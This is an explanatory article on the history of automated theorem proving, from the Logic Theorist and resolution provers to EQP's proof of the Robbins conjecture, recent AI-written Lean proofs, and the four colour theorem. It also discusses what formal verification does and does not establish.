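# Automated theorem proving from 1956 to 2026, and whether scaling AI systems changes the nature of the work

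## What a computer-checked proof is, and what it would mean for the work to change

Automated theorem proving is the use of computers to find or check mathematical proofs. It began in the 1950s with programs that proved elementary theorems of logic, and for most of its history working mathematicians could ignore it. In 2026 AI systems changed its scale. The mathematician Thomas Hales recounts in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026) that Anthropic's AI generated a machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, in 11 days. In November an AI wrote a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers. Reading the Fermat proof at ten seconds a line would take a person about eighteen years of full-time work.

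Mathematicians and philosophers disagree about whether scaling AI systems changes the nature of theorem proving or only increases the amount of it. Much of the disagreement depends on what a computer has checked when it checks a proof.

### Formal proofs

A proof in a mathematics journal is an argument in prose and symbols for other experts, and it leaves out whatever they can fill in. A formal proof spells out every detail in an artificial language with a fixed set of permitted steps, so that a purely mechanical process can verify it (Harrison 2008, *Formal Proof*).

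The definition comes from David Hilbert, about a hundred years ago. In the version that Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, gives, a proof is a list of statements. Every entry is either an axiom or the result of one rule: if the list already contains A, and also "if A then B", the author may add B. Take a toy case, in which lines 1, 2 and 4 serve as axioms:

1. n is divisible by 4.
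2. If n is divisible by 4, then n is even.
3. n is even.
4. If n is even, then n² is even.
5. n² is even.

To check line 3, a program looks for an earlier line and an "if … then" that leads from that line to line 3. It finds them at lines 1 and 2. The program only compares strings of symbols and doesn't use their meanings, so it would accept the same list if someone replaced "even" with a nonsense word throughout.

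Hilbert's definition became the official account of rigour. Nesterov, a doctoral student at Stanford, calls that account a convenient lie, since to his knowledge no mathematician has ever submitted a paper in that form. The reason is tedium. Harrison quotes Bourbaki, the French group that set out to rebuild mathematics on set theory, which estimated that even the tiniest early proof would take several hundred signs and gave up the idea. Mathematicians rely on referees and discussion instead, and these fail now and then. Harrison's example is a paper by J. E. Littlewood and a colleague in which a plus sign dropped out and turned a sum into a product. The false formula got through, and the authors built the rest of the argument on it. (The final result happened to be true.)

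### The statement and the proof are separate things

A formal proof establishes a formal statement, which is the theorem itself in the same artificial language. People say "the theorem" for both, and the habit hides a trap. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the blog of the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, illustrates it with Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no three positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Here is a close variant of his example in Lean, the system that most mathematicians now use for formal proofs:

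```
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ x y z n : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → x^n + y^n ≠ z^n
```

The first line names a proposition, and the second states it: for all natural numbers x, y, z and n, if n is at least 3, then xⁿ + yⁿ does not equal zⁿ. This is false, because Lean's natural numbers start at 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but it looks like Fermat's Last Theorem and Lean compiles it without an error.

Compiling shows only that the definition is a well-formed proposition. Nobody can prove this one, which is some protection, but its negation has a very short proof that sets all three numbers to zero and the exponent to 3. In *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI*, Klowden and Tao (2026) point out that an AI trying to settle the problem with zeros allowed might return a certified proof, correct at every step, that Fermat's Last Theorem is false.

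*What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (Asher, 2026) reproduces the repaired statement that Anthropic's AI proved, which adds the conditions 0 < a, 0 < b and 0 < c. The conditions on a and b are needed because 0ⁿ + 5ⁿ = 5ⁿ is also a counterexample. The condition on c excludes nothing more, since two positive numbers never add up to zero.

Any mathematician who knows Lean can spot the missing conditions in a two-line statement. Other statements are much longer because they use concepts that someone must first define. Buzzard describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, that rests on over 10,000 lines of definitions and supporting code. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its statement depends on definitions in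 about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all. He writes that by far the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. This is evidence because a misstated theorem will often be false, and so impossible to prove. It is weaker evidence against a misstatement that is true but easier to prove than the intended theorem.

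Conventions can also mislead readers in smaller ways. In Lean, 1/0 equals 0, and so does 0 − 1 when the numbers are natural numbers. Both choices are convenient and standard, as Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions* argues, but a reader who doesn't know them can misread a formal statement.

### Searching and checking

Checking a Hilbert-style proof always ends, because the proof is a finite list and checking each line means looking back through finitely many earlier ones. Real systems also check proofs quickly. Lean's creator reports that a new checker gets through all of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of 2.5 million lines, in about 100 seconds on eight threads (de Moura (2026), *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*).

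Finding a proof is harder than checking one. In 1928 Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a procedure that would decide whether any given statement of first-order logic is valid. First-order logic is the language of "and", "or", "not", "if … then", "for every object" and "there is an object", and a statement in it is valid if it holds whatever its symbols stand for. The question covers ordinary theorems too, because a theorem follows from its axioms when the statement "if the axioms hold, then the theorem holds" is valid. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each showed that no such procedure exists.

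The proof has two steps. First, suppose a program H could determine, for every program, whether it eventually stops. We could then build a program D that reads a program's text, uses H to determine whether that program stops when run on its own text, and then runs forever if it does and stops if it doesn't. When D runs on its own text, it stops if and only if it doesn't stop. This is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

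The second step expresses programs in logic. Any program has a finite list of rules, so a logician can write a first-order statement that if a machine begins from a given starting point and always follows those rules, it eventually stops. If the program stops after, say, 40 steps, a proof can follow the run step by step. If it never stops, the statement is false for the actual run, so it is not valid. A procedure that decided whether any first-order statement is valid would therefore also decide which programs stop, and no procedure can do that.

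A program can still find a proof of any first-order statement that has one. Kurt Gödel had shown that every valid first-order statement has a formal proof, which is a finite string of symbols. The program can therefore check all strings in order of length until it reaches a proof of the given statement. If there is no proof, it may run forever, and watching it run doesn't reveal whether it will eventually succeed. Running a second search for a proof of the opposite doesn't help in general. "There are at least two objects" is true in some worlds and false in others, so logic alone can neither prove nor refute it, and both searches would run forever.

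In practice, there are too many strings to search. An alphabet of 50 symbols yields about 10¹⁷⁰ strings of length 100. Useful programs apply rules of inference instead of listing strings, but even they waste effort. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Automated Reasoning* (2001) gives a small example, which is to prove that something is R, given that everything is P or Q, every P is R, and every Q is R. A naive method takes 21 lines and derives the same fact six times, while a method that always builds on its latest result takes eight lines. Real problems take thousands or hundreds of thousands of steps, so most of the skill is in choosing what to try next.

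### Two kinds of tool, and the kernel

An automated theorem prover takes a statement and searches for a proof without human guidance. A proof assistant, or interactive theorem prover, checks a formal proof that someone writes in it. Users of Lean, a proof assistant, write mostly in tactics, which are commands that carry out a step or a short search. For decades, the users of proof assistants were people. Now that AI agents write Lean, the user may itself be a program that searches for proofs, so the distinction between the two tools describes the software better than it describes how proofs are produced.

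A proof assistant is a large program that could contain many mistakes, so its designers confine trust to one small part, the kernel. In Lean, tactics build an explicit proof object with every step spelled out in the underlying logic, and the kernel then checks that object. A faulty tactic can build a bad object, but a sound kernel will reject it. In slides for the ITP School (2023), a course on interactive theorem proving, John Harrison writes that reliability rises dramatically when correctness depends on only a small amount of code. One contributor estimates in the Zulip Chat Archive (2024), the record of the Lean community's forum, that Lean's kernel is a couple of thousand lines of C++.

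This is why a person can reasonably believe a proof of 13 million lines that nobody has read. Its author may be careless, dishonest or a machine, because the reason to believe the proof is that the kernel applies the same rules to every line. Kernels can have bugs, and in July 2026 one let through a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture (de Moura (2026), *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*), which is why Lean's developers urge people to run several independent checkers on the same proof. More checkers would not catch the trap in the Fermat example. Lean's language reference separates whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means, and leaves the second question to human readers.

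### Six facts about any proof

A proof from 1956 and a proof from 2026 have little in common on the surface. Six facts make them comparable.

- Who chose the statement. Someone picks the problem, and for a formal proof someone also writes the formal statement. An expert may or may not have read it.
- What found the argument. In the Fermat case people had found it in the 1990s, and the AI turned it into a formal proof, a task that goes by the name of formalization, or autoformalization when an AI does it. In the Riemann case an AI wrote the proof.
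- What checked it: referees, a special-purpose program, or a kernel.
- How much of it a person can read. This can be all of it, an outline, or only the statement. Line counts are a rough guide here, because they measure the writer as well as the mathematics. Hales mentions an AI-made proof about sphere packing in 24 dimensions that came to about 500,000 lines and that later pruning cut to about 200,000.
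- What it cost in labour and in computing. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work for about 500,000 lines. The 11 days for Fermat are so short because machines did the writing, and days don't measure the computing bill.
- What others could reuse. Mathlib holds nearly 300,000 theorems, and anyone who needs one can cite it instead of proving it again. Other proofs settle one question and leave nothing that a second project can build on.

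### Three things that could change

"The nature of the work" covers at least three things that can change independently: why people believe a theorem, who does which part of the job, and what a proof is for.

Mathematicians have mostly believed a theorem because experts they trust read the proof and found no fault. Klowden and Tao add that an experienced reader judges by "smell" before checking any line, asking whether the argument has a strategy and whether the strategy explains the result. A formal proof gives a different reason for belief, which is that the kernel accepted it. One project verified a theorem of Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist who had admitted to small lingering doubts about his own proof. According to a talk by the developers of Lean (2026), Johan Commelin's team checked the proof in Lean with only minor corrections and without fully understanding it. Greater length alone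 changes little, because the kernel gives the same kind of reason to believe a proof of a hundred lines as one of 13 million. That reason gets weaker only when the definitions behind the statement also grow past what anyone reads.

The division of labour is easier to observe. Somebody has to pose the problem, find the argument, write out the details, check them, and explain the result to others. Machines can take over any one of these jobs without the others. Klowden and Tao expect mathematicians to specialize, some in directing AI assistants and some in proposing new directions. In March 2026 they still judged formalization too tedious for systematic use, because it took five to ten times the effort of writing the ordinary proof. Anthropic's Fermat proof came out that September, so machines took over formalization within half a year.

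Purpose is the most contested of the three. On what philosophers call the Standard View, an ordinary proof is good because, with enough work, someone could turn it into a formal one. If so, the formal proof is the real thing, and a machine that produces formal proofs does what mathematicians have always done. Weatherall and Wolfson (2026), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, reject this view. They argue that formal correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to serve its purpose in mathematics, and that producing correct proofs is not in itself a contribution to the subject. Klowden and Tao worry about "odorless" proofs, which pass every check but teach the reader very little. *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* (July 2026) likewise argues that what is new is people's ability to produce correct mathematics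 at scale without going through the process that used to produce understanding.

Hales instead emphasizes the consistency of mathematics and its reliability in support of science and civilization. For that purpose, an unreadable proof is very valuable if its check is sound and its statement is correct.

Weatherall and Wolfson return to a thought experiment that the philosopher Yehuda Rav published in 1999, about an oracle that can tell whether any mathematical proposition is true. Rav thought it would end mathematics, because new methods and concepts come from the struggle to find proofs, and nobody would struggle if they could ask the oracle. He also held that automated provers cannot have new ideas. That was a safe assumption in 1999, but it no longer is, now that an AI has written a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The question that remains from his argument is whether people get any ideas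 from a proof they did not have to look for.

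## The first automatic provers, from the Logic Theorist to the Robbins conjecture

In 1954 the logician Martin Davis programmed the vacuum-tube computer at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton to decide whether statements about adding whole numbers are true. The method he used dated from 1929 and always reaches the right answer, but extremely slowly. Davis wrote in *The Early History of Automated Deduction* (2001) that the program's great triumph was to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even.

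Researchers could then either study how people find proofs and write programs that do the same, or build on the algorithms that logicians had already worked out on paper. For years the two camps saw each other as opponents and, in Davis's account, mostly talked past each other.

### A program that worked backwards

In 1956, Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon built the Logic Theorist as a step towards a theory of how people solve problems. It looked for proofs of theorems from the opening chapters of *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. These chapters cover propositional logic, in which letters stand for whole statements and the only connecting words are "not", "and", "or", "if … then" and "if and only if".

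Theorem 2.45 is typical. It says that if "P or Q" is false, then P is false. Suppose the program already has two earlier theorems:

- If A, then A or B.
- If A implies B, then not-B implies not-A.

The end of the second theorem matches the goal if A stands for P and B stands for "P or Q". So it is enough to prove the first half of that theorem with the same substitutions, "P implies (P or Q)". This new goal is the first theorem with the letters changed, so the proof is complete. The Logic Theorist worked backwards like this, from the goal to a smaller goal, until it reached something it already had. A goal usually matches the ends of several theorems, so the program had to choose one, with no guarantee of choosing well.

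The Logic Theorist proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in *Principia*. For theorem 2.85 it found a new proof that was better than the one its inventors expected, according to History of Information's *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program*. Most of the 14 failures happened because the program ran out of time or memory. It took 12 minutes to prove theorem 2.45 and gave up after 23 minutes on theorem 2.31, which only regroups three statements joined by "or".

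### Wang's reply

In the summer of 1958 the logician Hao Wang wrote three programs at an IBM laboratory, and he described them in *Toward Mechanical Mathematics* (Wang, 1960). The first was for propositional logic and made no attempt to imitate a person. It keeps two lists, and the claim is always that if everything on the left is true, then something on the right is true. Here is its proof of theorem 2.45:

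| Step | Left | Right | What changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | not (P or Q) | not P | the theorem |
| 2 | (empty) | not P; P or Q | "not" on the left: move the rest to the right |
| 3 | P | P or Q | "not" on the right: move the rest to the left |
| 4 | P | P; Q | "or" on the right: list both parts |

Only single letters remain in step 4, and P is on both sides, so the claim holds. If no letter had been on both sides, making every left-hand letter true and every right-hand letter false would have given a counterexample. Some rules split the claim into two, and the program must check both. Every rule removes one connecting word, so the procedure always stops with a proof or a disproof.

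Wang's program proved theorem 2.45 in about 3 seconds and theorem 2.31 in about 6. It proved all 52 of the Logic Theorist's theorems in under 5 minutes. The whole list of about 220 theorems from the first five chapters took 37 minutes, with fewer than 3 spent on calculation and the rest on reading cards and printing. Wang's IBM 704 was faster than the RAND Corporation's JOHNNIAC, which ran the Logic Theorist. But his program's calculation for theorem 2.45 took less than a quarter of a second, while the Logic Theorist took 12 minutes, and hardware alone can't account for a factor of almost 3,000.

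Wang moved on to first-order logic, which adds "for every" and "there is". His third program took an hour to prove about 85% of the 150 or so first-order theorems in *Principia*. The Harvard Crimson reported in *Mathematician Cites Limits of Computers* that by July 1960 a later version on IBM's Stretch computer had proved 376 theorems in nine minutes, after Wang had spent seven hours putting them into code.

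Newell, Shaw and Simon had defended their approach by pointing out that a program trying every possible proof in turn would need thousands of years to prove theorem 2.45. Wang thought it unfair to judge all algorithms by such a bad one. He considered their own method excessive for the task and still inadequate, writing that they had "failed even to kill the chicken with their butcher's knife".

Wang was right about the algorithms, but the Logic Theorist's designers wanted to know how people solve problems, and finding proofs quickly reveals little about that. The two programs also had different tasks. Wang's received only the statements of the theorems and didn't try to give proofs in Whitehead and Russell's style, as Davis (2011) pointed out in *Has Principia Mathematica been formally verified?*. Both approaches influenced later work. Many later provers adopted the Logic Theorist's method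 of working backwards through smaller goals, which people also use when they write tactic proofs in Lean.

Wang hoped to go beyond *Principia*. He spoke of "buying originality with plodding", and he expected machines to formalize known proofs first and prove difficult new theorems later. His second program tested whether a machine could also choose theorems. It formed about 14,000 propositions an hour, of which about one in 14 was a theorem, and kept the theorems except for a few trivial kinds. After several hours the printout was so long that he did not try to analyse it, and the program had no useful way to measure which theorems people would want.

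Wang also discovered that every first-order theorem in *Principia* can be rewritten so that all the "for every" phrases come before all the "there is" phrases. A procedure can always decide whether a statement of that form is valid, but Church and Turing had shown that no such procedure exists for first-order logic in general, so his results did not extend that far. Even in propositional logic the method could be slow. One theorem has 13 occurrences of "if and only if", each of which splits the problem in two, and its full proof has about 16,000 lines, which Wang estimated would take five hours to print.

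### From Herbrand's theorem to resolution

A prover for all of first-order logic usually works by refutation. It takes the axioms, adds the denial of the conclusion, and looks for a contradiction. Take three statements, of which the third denies what we want to prove:

1. For every x, if x is even, then x + 2 is even.
2. 0 is even.
3. 0 + 2 + 2 is not even.

A "for every" statement can cover infinitely many cases, but the French logician Jacques Herbrand proved in 1930 that a contradiction can always be found using finitely many. If a set of "for every" statements is contradictory, one can replace the variables with particular expressions, built from the symbols in the problem, to get a finite list of statements that contradict each other in propositional logic. Any "there is" must first be replaced by a name for the thing that exists, so "every x has a parent" becomes "p(x) is a parent of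 x". In our example, two cases of statement 1 are enough, with x as 0 and with x as 0 + 2. If 0 is even then 0 + 2 is even, and if 0 + 2 is even then 0 + 2 + 2 is even, which contradicts statement 3.

So a program can list particular cases in batches, and after each batch check whether the list is contradictory. Paul Gilmore's program of 1960 did this without any guidance, and it proved only the simplest theorems. Davis and the philosopher Hilary Putnam blamed the way it checked each batch. They spent the summer of 1958 on a better check, with money from the US National Security Agency. Their method writes everything as clauses, which are lists of alternatives joined by "or", and then simplifies:

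- If a clause has only one alternative left, that alternative must be true, so cross out its opposite everywhere.
- If a letter occurs only unnegated, or only negated, give it the value that makes its clauses true and drop them.
- Otherwise pick a letter and remove it by combining the clauses that contain it with the clauses that contain its negation.

George Logemann and Donald Loveland tried to program this and found that the last rule used too much memory. They replaced it with a split, in which the program supposes first that the letter is true and then that it is false, and they stored the waiting cases on tape. This version became the basis of SAT solvers.

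The check now ran quickly, but the programs still proved nothing very interesting because there were too many cases. Suppose a problem has one constant and one operation that combines two things, such as multiplication. There are 2 expressions with the operation nested at most once, 5 with it nested at most twice, then 26, 677 and 458,330. The associative law, (xy)z = x(yz), has three variables, so it has 26³ = 17,576 particular cases at nesting depth three and more than 310 million at depth four. Almost all of them are useless in any given proof.

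In 1960 the Swedish logician Dag Prawitz saw that a program could put off choosing which expressions to substitute for variables until it needed them. In 1965 J. A. Robinson turned this idea into a single rule, resolution. The rule applies to two clauses, "A or C" and "not B or D", when filling in variables can make A and B identical. It fills in those variables throughout both clauses, cancels A against not-B, and keeps "C or D".

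Unification finds values for the variables that make two expressions match. For example, R(x, f(a, y)) matches R(b, z) when x is set to b and z to f(a, y). Setting y to b as well would also work, but it might restrict the proof unnecessarily. The rule therefore uses the most general match, which leaves y open.

Statement 1 becomes the clause "x is not even, or x + 2 is even", and the refutation takes three steps:

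- Match "x + 2 is even" in clause 1 with the denial in clause 3. This sets x to 0 + 2. Cancelling leaves clause 4: 0 + 2 is not even.
- Match clause 1 with clause 4, which sets x to 0. This leaves clause 5: 0 is not even.
- Clause 5 and clause 2 cancel completely. The empty clause that remains is the contradiction.

The program got x = 0 + 2 and x = 0 from the matching, so nobody had to list the cases. Robinson proved that resolution, together with a rule for merging repeated alternatives, derives the empty clause from any contradictory set of clauses.

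### How the clauses multiply

That guarantee sets no limit on how long the program takes. If we add a fourth statement to the example, that if x is even then x × 2 is even, the program starts from "0 is even" and gets two new facts in the first round, four in the second and eight in the third. It compares symbols and does no arithmetic, so it treats 0 × 2 as different from 0. It has 2,046 new facts after ten rounds and more than two million after twenty. This count leaves out what the program gets by combining clauses 1 and 4 with each other.

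A strategy is a rule about which clauses to combine. In 1965 Larry Wos and colleagues proposed one of the most powerful, which they named set of support. It lets the program combine two clauses only if at least one descends from the denied conclusion, because the axioms are presumably consistent and combining them with each other won't yield a contradiction. Suppose the conclusion is that some expression built from 0 by twenty additions and doublings is even. Starting from the denial, the program derives one clause at each step, because only one rule matches the outermost operation. It reaches the contradiction after 21 steps instead of deriving two million facts.

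Working backwards is less effective than the example suggests. With an axiom such as "if x < y and y < z, then x < z", the goal a < c becomes two goals, a < y and y < c, with y unspecified, and each of those can split again in the same way. In 1974 the computer scientist David Plaisted built a prover that worked backwards. It struggled to prove that if every element of a group gives the identity when multiplied by itself, then the order of multiplication doesn't matter, which is an exercise in a first algebra course. He gave up on the approach, as he recalls in *History and Prospects for First-Order Automated Deduction* (2015).

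Other strategies discard clauses. If the program has proved that R holds of everything, it can drop the separate fact that R holds of a. It can also prefer short clauses, or reject clauses above a certain length. A length limit can discard clauses the proof needs, so the user gives up Robinson's guarantee in exchange for speed. Davis notes that resolution alone could easily produce many thousands of clauses without reaching a proof. Much of the work on provers after 1965 went into choosing which clauses to combine next.

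### EQP and the Robbins conjecture

Researchers at Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, were the first to put serious effort into programming resolution. One of them, William McCune, rewrote the lab's slow prover as Otter, which was much faster, and then wrote EQP, which handles only equations. In 1996 EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, which had been open for about sixty years.

The question concerns Boolean algebra, the algebra of "or", "and" and "not". Write + for "or" and n(x) for "not x". In 1933 the mathematician Edward Huntington showed that all the laws of Boolean algebra follow from three equations. Two say that the order and the grouping of a sum don't matter. The third is

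n(n(x) + y) + n(n(x) + n(y)) = x.

His student Herbert Robbins conjectured that a shorter equation, with one "not" fewer, would do instead:

n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x.

This equation holds in ordinary logic. The first inner part is true when x and y are both false, and the second is true when x is false and y is true. So at least one of them is true exactly when x is false, and the outer "not" turns this back into x. The hard question is whether any + and n that satisfy these three equations must also obey every other law of Boolean algebra, including n(n(x)) = x. Robbins and Huntington couldn't settle it, and neither could the many students and colleagues the logician Alfred Tarski gave it to.

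Steve Winker made one important advance by hand. Around 1980 he started to look for extra conditions that would make a Robbins algebra Boolean, and in 1982 he proved that a very weak one is enough, namely that there are two elements C and D with n(C + D) = n(C). This is trivial in Boolean algebra (take D to be C), but nobody could derive it from Robbins's equation.

This gave EQP its target. McCune's *Robbins Algebras Are Boolean* (1996) lists the two statements from which the program had to derive a contradiction: Robbins's equation and the claim that n(x + y) never equals n(x). EQP's main rule replaces equals with equals after unification. For example, given n(n(u)) = u and n(x) + x = 1, it sets x to n(u), so that the left side of the first equation appears inside the second, and derives u + n(u) = 1.

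EQP's matching also ignored the order and grouping of sums, so it could store x + (y + z) and (z + x) + y as one expression and needed no steps to turn one into the other. But this lets sums match in a huge number of ways. For example, x + x + x matches y + z + u + v in 1,044,569 ways, according to Hurd's *Automated Reasoning Methods Used to Prove the Robbins Conjecture* (2004). McCune had the program keep only the simplest matches, which cut the number to 139, though he knew that this could block every route to a proof.

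According to his Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry, *Robbins equation*, McCune ran fourteen searches of several days each, with different limits on the size of equations and different rules for choosing the next one. They took about five weeks of computer time in total. The successful search ran for about eight days on one processor with 30 megabytes of memory and finished on 10 October 1996 with a fifteen-line proof. Nobody noticed until the next day, the mathematician Michael Beeson writes in *The Mechanization of Mathematics*.

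"Proofs found by programs are always questionable," McCune wrote, and he had this one checked. EQP couldn't yet write out every detail, so he used its proof to guide Otter to another proof of the same theorem. Otter wrote out each step in full, and a very simple program, short enough for people to inspect, checked the result, much as a proof assistant's kernel does. He checked Winker's lemmas the same way. Other people also checked the proof by hand.

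On 10 December the *New York Times* ran the story on its front page under the headline "Computer Math Proof Shows Reasoning Power". The newspaper said the proof "would have been called creative if a human had thought of it". Robbins, who was 81, told the paper he was glad he had lived to see it. McCune described the computer as "just another colleague, one that is sometimes helpful, but often not". His group's *Corrections and Comments on Robbins Story in the NY Times* (Argonne National Laboratory) objected to the newspaper's remark that earlier computer proofs had been of easy conjectures. It also said that the theorem had a few theoretical uses but no practical ones that the group knew of. On a mailing list the same day, Lyle Burkhead (1996) pointed out in *breakthrough in AI* that the program had not thought up the conjecture itself, and that proving a theorem about Boolean algebra is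 different from proving one in complex analysis.

People chose the statement, the intermediate target and the settings for EQP, and the program found a proof that good mathematicians had missed. McCune wrote in his encyclopedia entry that mathematicians and logicians had studied EQP's proofs carefully but gained little insight into the nature of the problem. Every proof of the conjecture known by 2000 was based on EQP's.

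Some people then worked on making the proof readable. The topologist Louis Kauffman (2001), in *The Robbins problem*, rewrote Boolean algebra in a new notation and used it to fill in the steps so that a person could follow them. He argued that changing notation can matter as much as changing language, and that his notation let people into an area that only computers had been able to enter. Bob Veroff (2002), in *Robbins Algebra*, used Otter to combine the chain of lemmas into one derivation of Huntington's equation. Kauffman's work weakens the idea that a machine's proof must remain inaccessible to people. But a reader who can follow each line may still not know why the theorem is true, which was McCune's complaint.

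### Why such successes stayed rare

Simon predicted in the 1950s that a computer would prove an important new theorem within ten years. Beeson dates the fulfilment of that prediction to the *Times* story. Writing a few years after the story, he estimated that fewer than 100 theorems had first been proved by a computer, though what counts is somewhat vague. One of the earliest, from 1966, was partly accidental. A person guiding a program named SAM towards a known theorem noticed that an equation it had derived answered a related open question. Beeson also thought, correctly for about two decades, that a five-hundred-page computer proof of a famous open question was not imminent.

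Most of the successes listed in Argonne National Laboratory's *New Results* are answers to small questions in algebra and logic, such as whether one equation can replace several. These questions suit a prover because a person can state everything the program needs in a few short lines. Most mathematics rests on long chains of definitions and earlier theorems. Each one that the user adds gives the program more to combine, so the knowledge a mathematician would rely on can make the search harder.

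The program also had no way to tell which steps led toward a proof. Plaisted compared a resolution prover to a "prolific but not very well organized mathematician filling notebooks with trivial deductions", who now and then stumbles on something interesting. He wanted provers to use examples, as people do when they test an idea about groups on a group they know. Herbert Gelernter's geometry program of 1959 had already used the coordinates of a diagram to check which lines and angles looked equal, and guided its search accordingly. General provers mostly worked on the symbols alone. Programs that learn from experience which step to try next, such as AlphaProof, came much later.

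Stephen Wolfram, the creator of the software Mathematica, tried provers from the 1970s onwards and found that they also needed extensive help, usually from whoever had written them, to prove anything difficult. By the late 1990s, he says in Wolfram Science's *Automated theorem proving*, some of them routinely gave proofs hundreds of steps long with little or no guidance. These proofs were hard to read, mostly because they lacked the larger concepts that people use to organize an argument. One example is the proof for Wolfram's own very short axiom for Boolean algebra, which he was still challenging readers to understand twenty-five years later in *Who Can Understand the Proof?*.

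Provers of this kind are still in use and have become much stronger. According to the 2024 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, more capable programs such as Vampire have superseded Otter. Vampire, by Andrei Voronkov and colleagues, and E, another leading prover, are both basically resolution provers. Both choose automatically among many strategies, roughly as McCune did by hand in his fourteen searches. *A Sketch of the History and State of Automated Deduction* (Plaisted, 2015) reported that Vampire was winning most of the classes in the field's annual competition.

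In 2015 Vampire also had a new component, AVATAR, that brought back the split of Logemann and Loveland. When a clause consists of parts that share no variables, AVATAR assumes that one part is true, uses resolution to derive the consequences, and goes back to try another part if it reaches a contradiction. Plaisted reported that AVATAR had proved hundreds of test problems that no automatic first-order prover had solved before. It also settled an open question about semigroups, sets with an associative multiplication, by solving more than 10,000 cases one at a time.

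Many people now use these provers only through a proof assistant. Isabelle, a proof assistant developed in Cambridge and Munich, has a tool named Sledgehammer that sends the user's current goal to outside provers. If one of them finds a proof, Sledgehammer uses the lemmas from that proof to prove the goal again inside Isabelle, so users don't have to trust the outside prover. Plaisted quotes a saying among its users: "Plan A: Sledgehammer Plan B: Think". When plan A works, he adds, they can worry less about how to prove a lemma, or even about what it means.

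## The four colour theorem and proofs no one can read through

People checked EQP's fifteen-line proof of the Robbins conjecture by hand. Twenty years earlier, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois had announced a proof that nobody could check that way. Their theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries get different colours. Each country must be in one piece, and countries that touch only at a point don't count as neighbours.

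Francis Guthrie, a recent graduate, noticed in 1852 that four colours seemed to be enough to colour any map, and his question soon reached the mathematician Augustus De Morgan, who couldn't answer it. The barrister Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, but Percy Heawood found a mistake in it 11 years later. Appel and Haken followed Kempe's plan and repaired the step that had failed.

### Kempe's plan

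If some maps needed five colours, there would be one with the fewest countries, and any map with fewer countries than that would need at most four colours. Kempe set out to show that this smallest map cannot exist.

We need only consider maps in which exactly three countries meet at every corner. Leonhard Euler showed that a map with N corners, F countries (counting the area outside) and E borders satisfies N + F − E = 2. Three borders end at each corner and each border has two ends, so 3N = 2E. Combining these equations gives 2E = 6F − 12. Each border separates two countries, so adding up every country's number of neighbours also gives 2E. The average number of neighbours is therefore a little below six, so some country has five or fewer.

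Suppose this country has at most three neighbours. Erasing one of its borders merges it with a neighbour and leaves a map with one country fewer, so four colours are enough for the new map. When the border is restored, the country's neighbours use at most three colours, so the country can be recoloured with a fourth. The original map therefore needs only four colours, which contradicts the assumption.

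Four neighbours may use up all four colours. Say the northern one is red, the eastern green, the southern blue and the western yellow. We start from the northern neighbour and collect every country we can reach by passing only through red and blue ones. If this chain doesn't include the southern neighbour, we exchange red and blue throughout it. The colouring is still valid, the northern neighbour is now blue, and red is free. If the chain does include the southern neighbour, it separates east from west. A chain of green and yellow countries that starts in the east can't cross it, so we can exchange green and yellow in that chain, which frees green.

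With five neighbours Kempe sometimes needed two exchanges, and he missed that the first can break up the chains on which the second depends.

### Larger configurations

Kempe's argument rests on a list of configurations, which are small arrangements of countries. The list must be unavoidable, meaning that every smallest counterexample contains at least one item on it. Each item must also be reducible, meaning that no smallest counterexample can contain it. If a list has both properties, there is no counterexample. The four items on Kempe's list were single countries with two, three, four and five neighbours, and his method works for all but the last. George Birkhoff showed in 1913 that a certain group of four countries, each with five neighbours, is reducible, even though the method fails for one such country alone. So mathematicians could hope to replace Kempe's last item with many larger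 ones. In 1950 Heinrich Heesch estimated that about 10,000 would be enough.

A program can test whether a configuration is reducible by looking at the ring of countries around it:

1. List every way to colour the ring.
2. Mark the colourings that extend to the countries inside.
3. For each unmarked colouring, check whether an exchange of colours outside the ring can always turn it into a marked one. If so, mark it too. The program doesn't know what the rest of the map looks like, but chains can't cross, so they can connect the countries of the ring in only finitely many ways.
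4. Repeat step 3 until it adds no more marks.

If every colouring is marked, the configuration is reducible. The rest of the map has fewer countries, so it has a four-colouring, and exchanges can turn that colouring into one that extends to the configuration. If some colourings stay unmarked, the configuration may still be reducible by a stronger method, such as one Birkhoff had found.

The largest rings in Appel and Haken's proof have 14 countries. A ring of that size has 199,291 colourings, not counting those that differ only by renaming the colours. Each additional country triples that number, and Appel and Haken estimated that it quadrupled the computing time. If their list had needed a thousand configurations with rings of 18, the computers of the day would have taken more than 11 years to check them.

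They used Heesch's discharging method to show that a list is unavoidable. Each country starts with a charge of 6 minus its number of neighbours, and by Euler's formula the charges always add up to 12. A fixed rule then moves charge between countries without changing the total, so some country must end with a positive charge, and we can work out what its surroundings look like.

We can assume that every country has at least five neighbours, because Kempe had dealt with those that have fewer. In a simple example from Appel and Haken, each country with five neighbours has a charge of 1 and transfers 1/5 to every neighbour that has seven or more neighbours of its own.

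- A country with five neighbours keeps some charge only if one of its neighbours has five or six.
- A country with six starts at zero and receives nothing.
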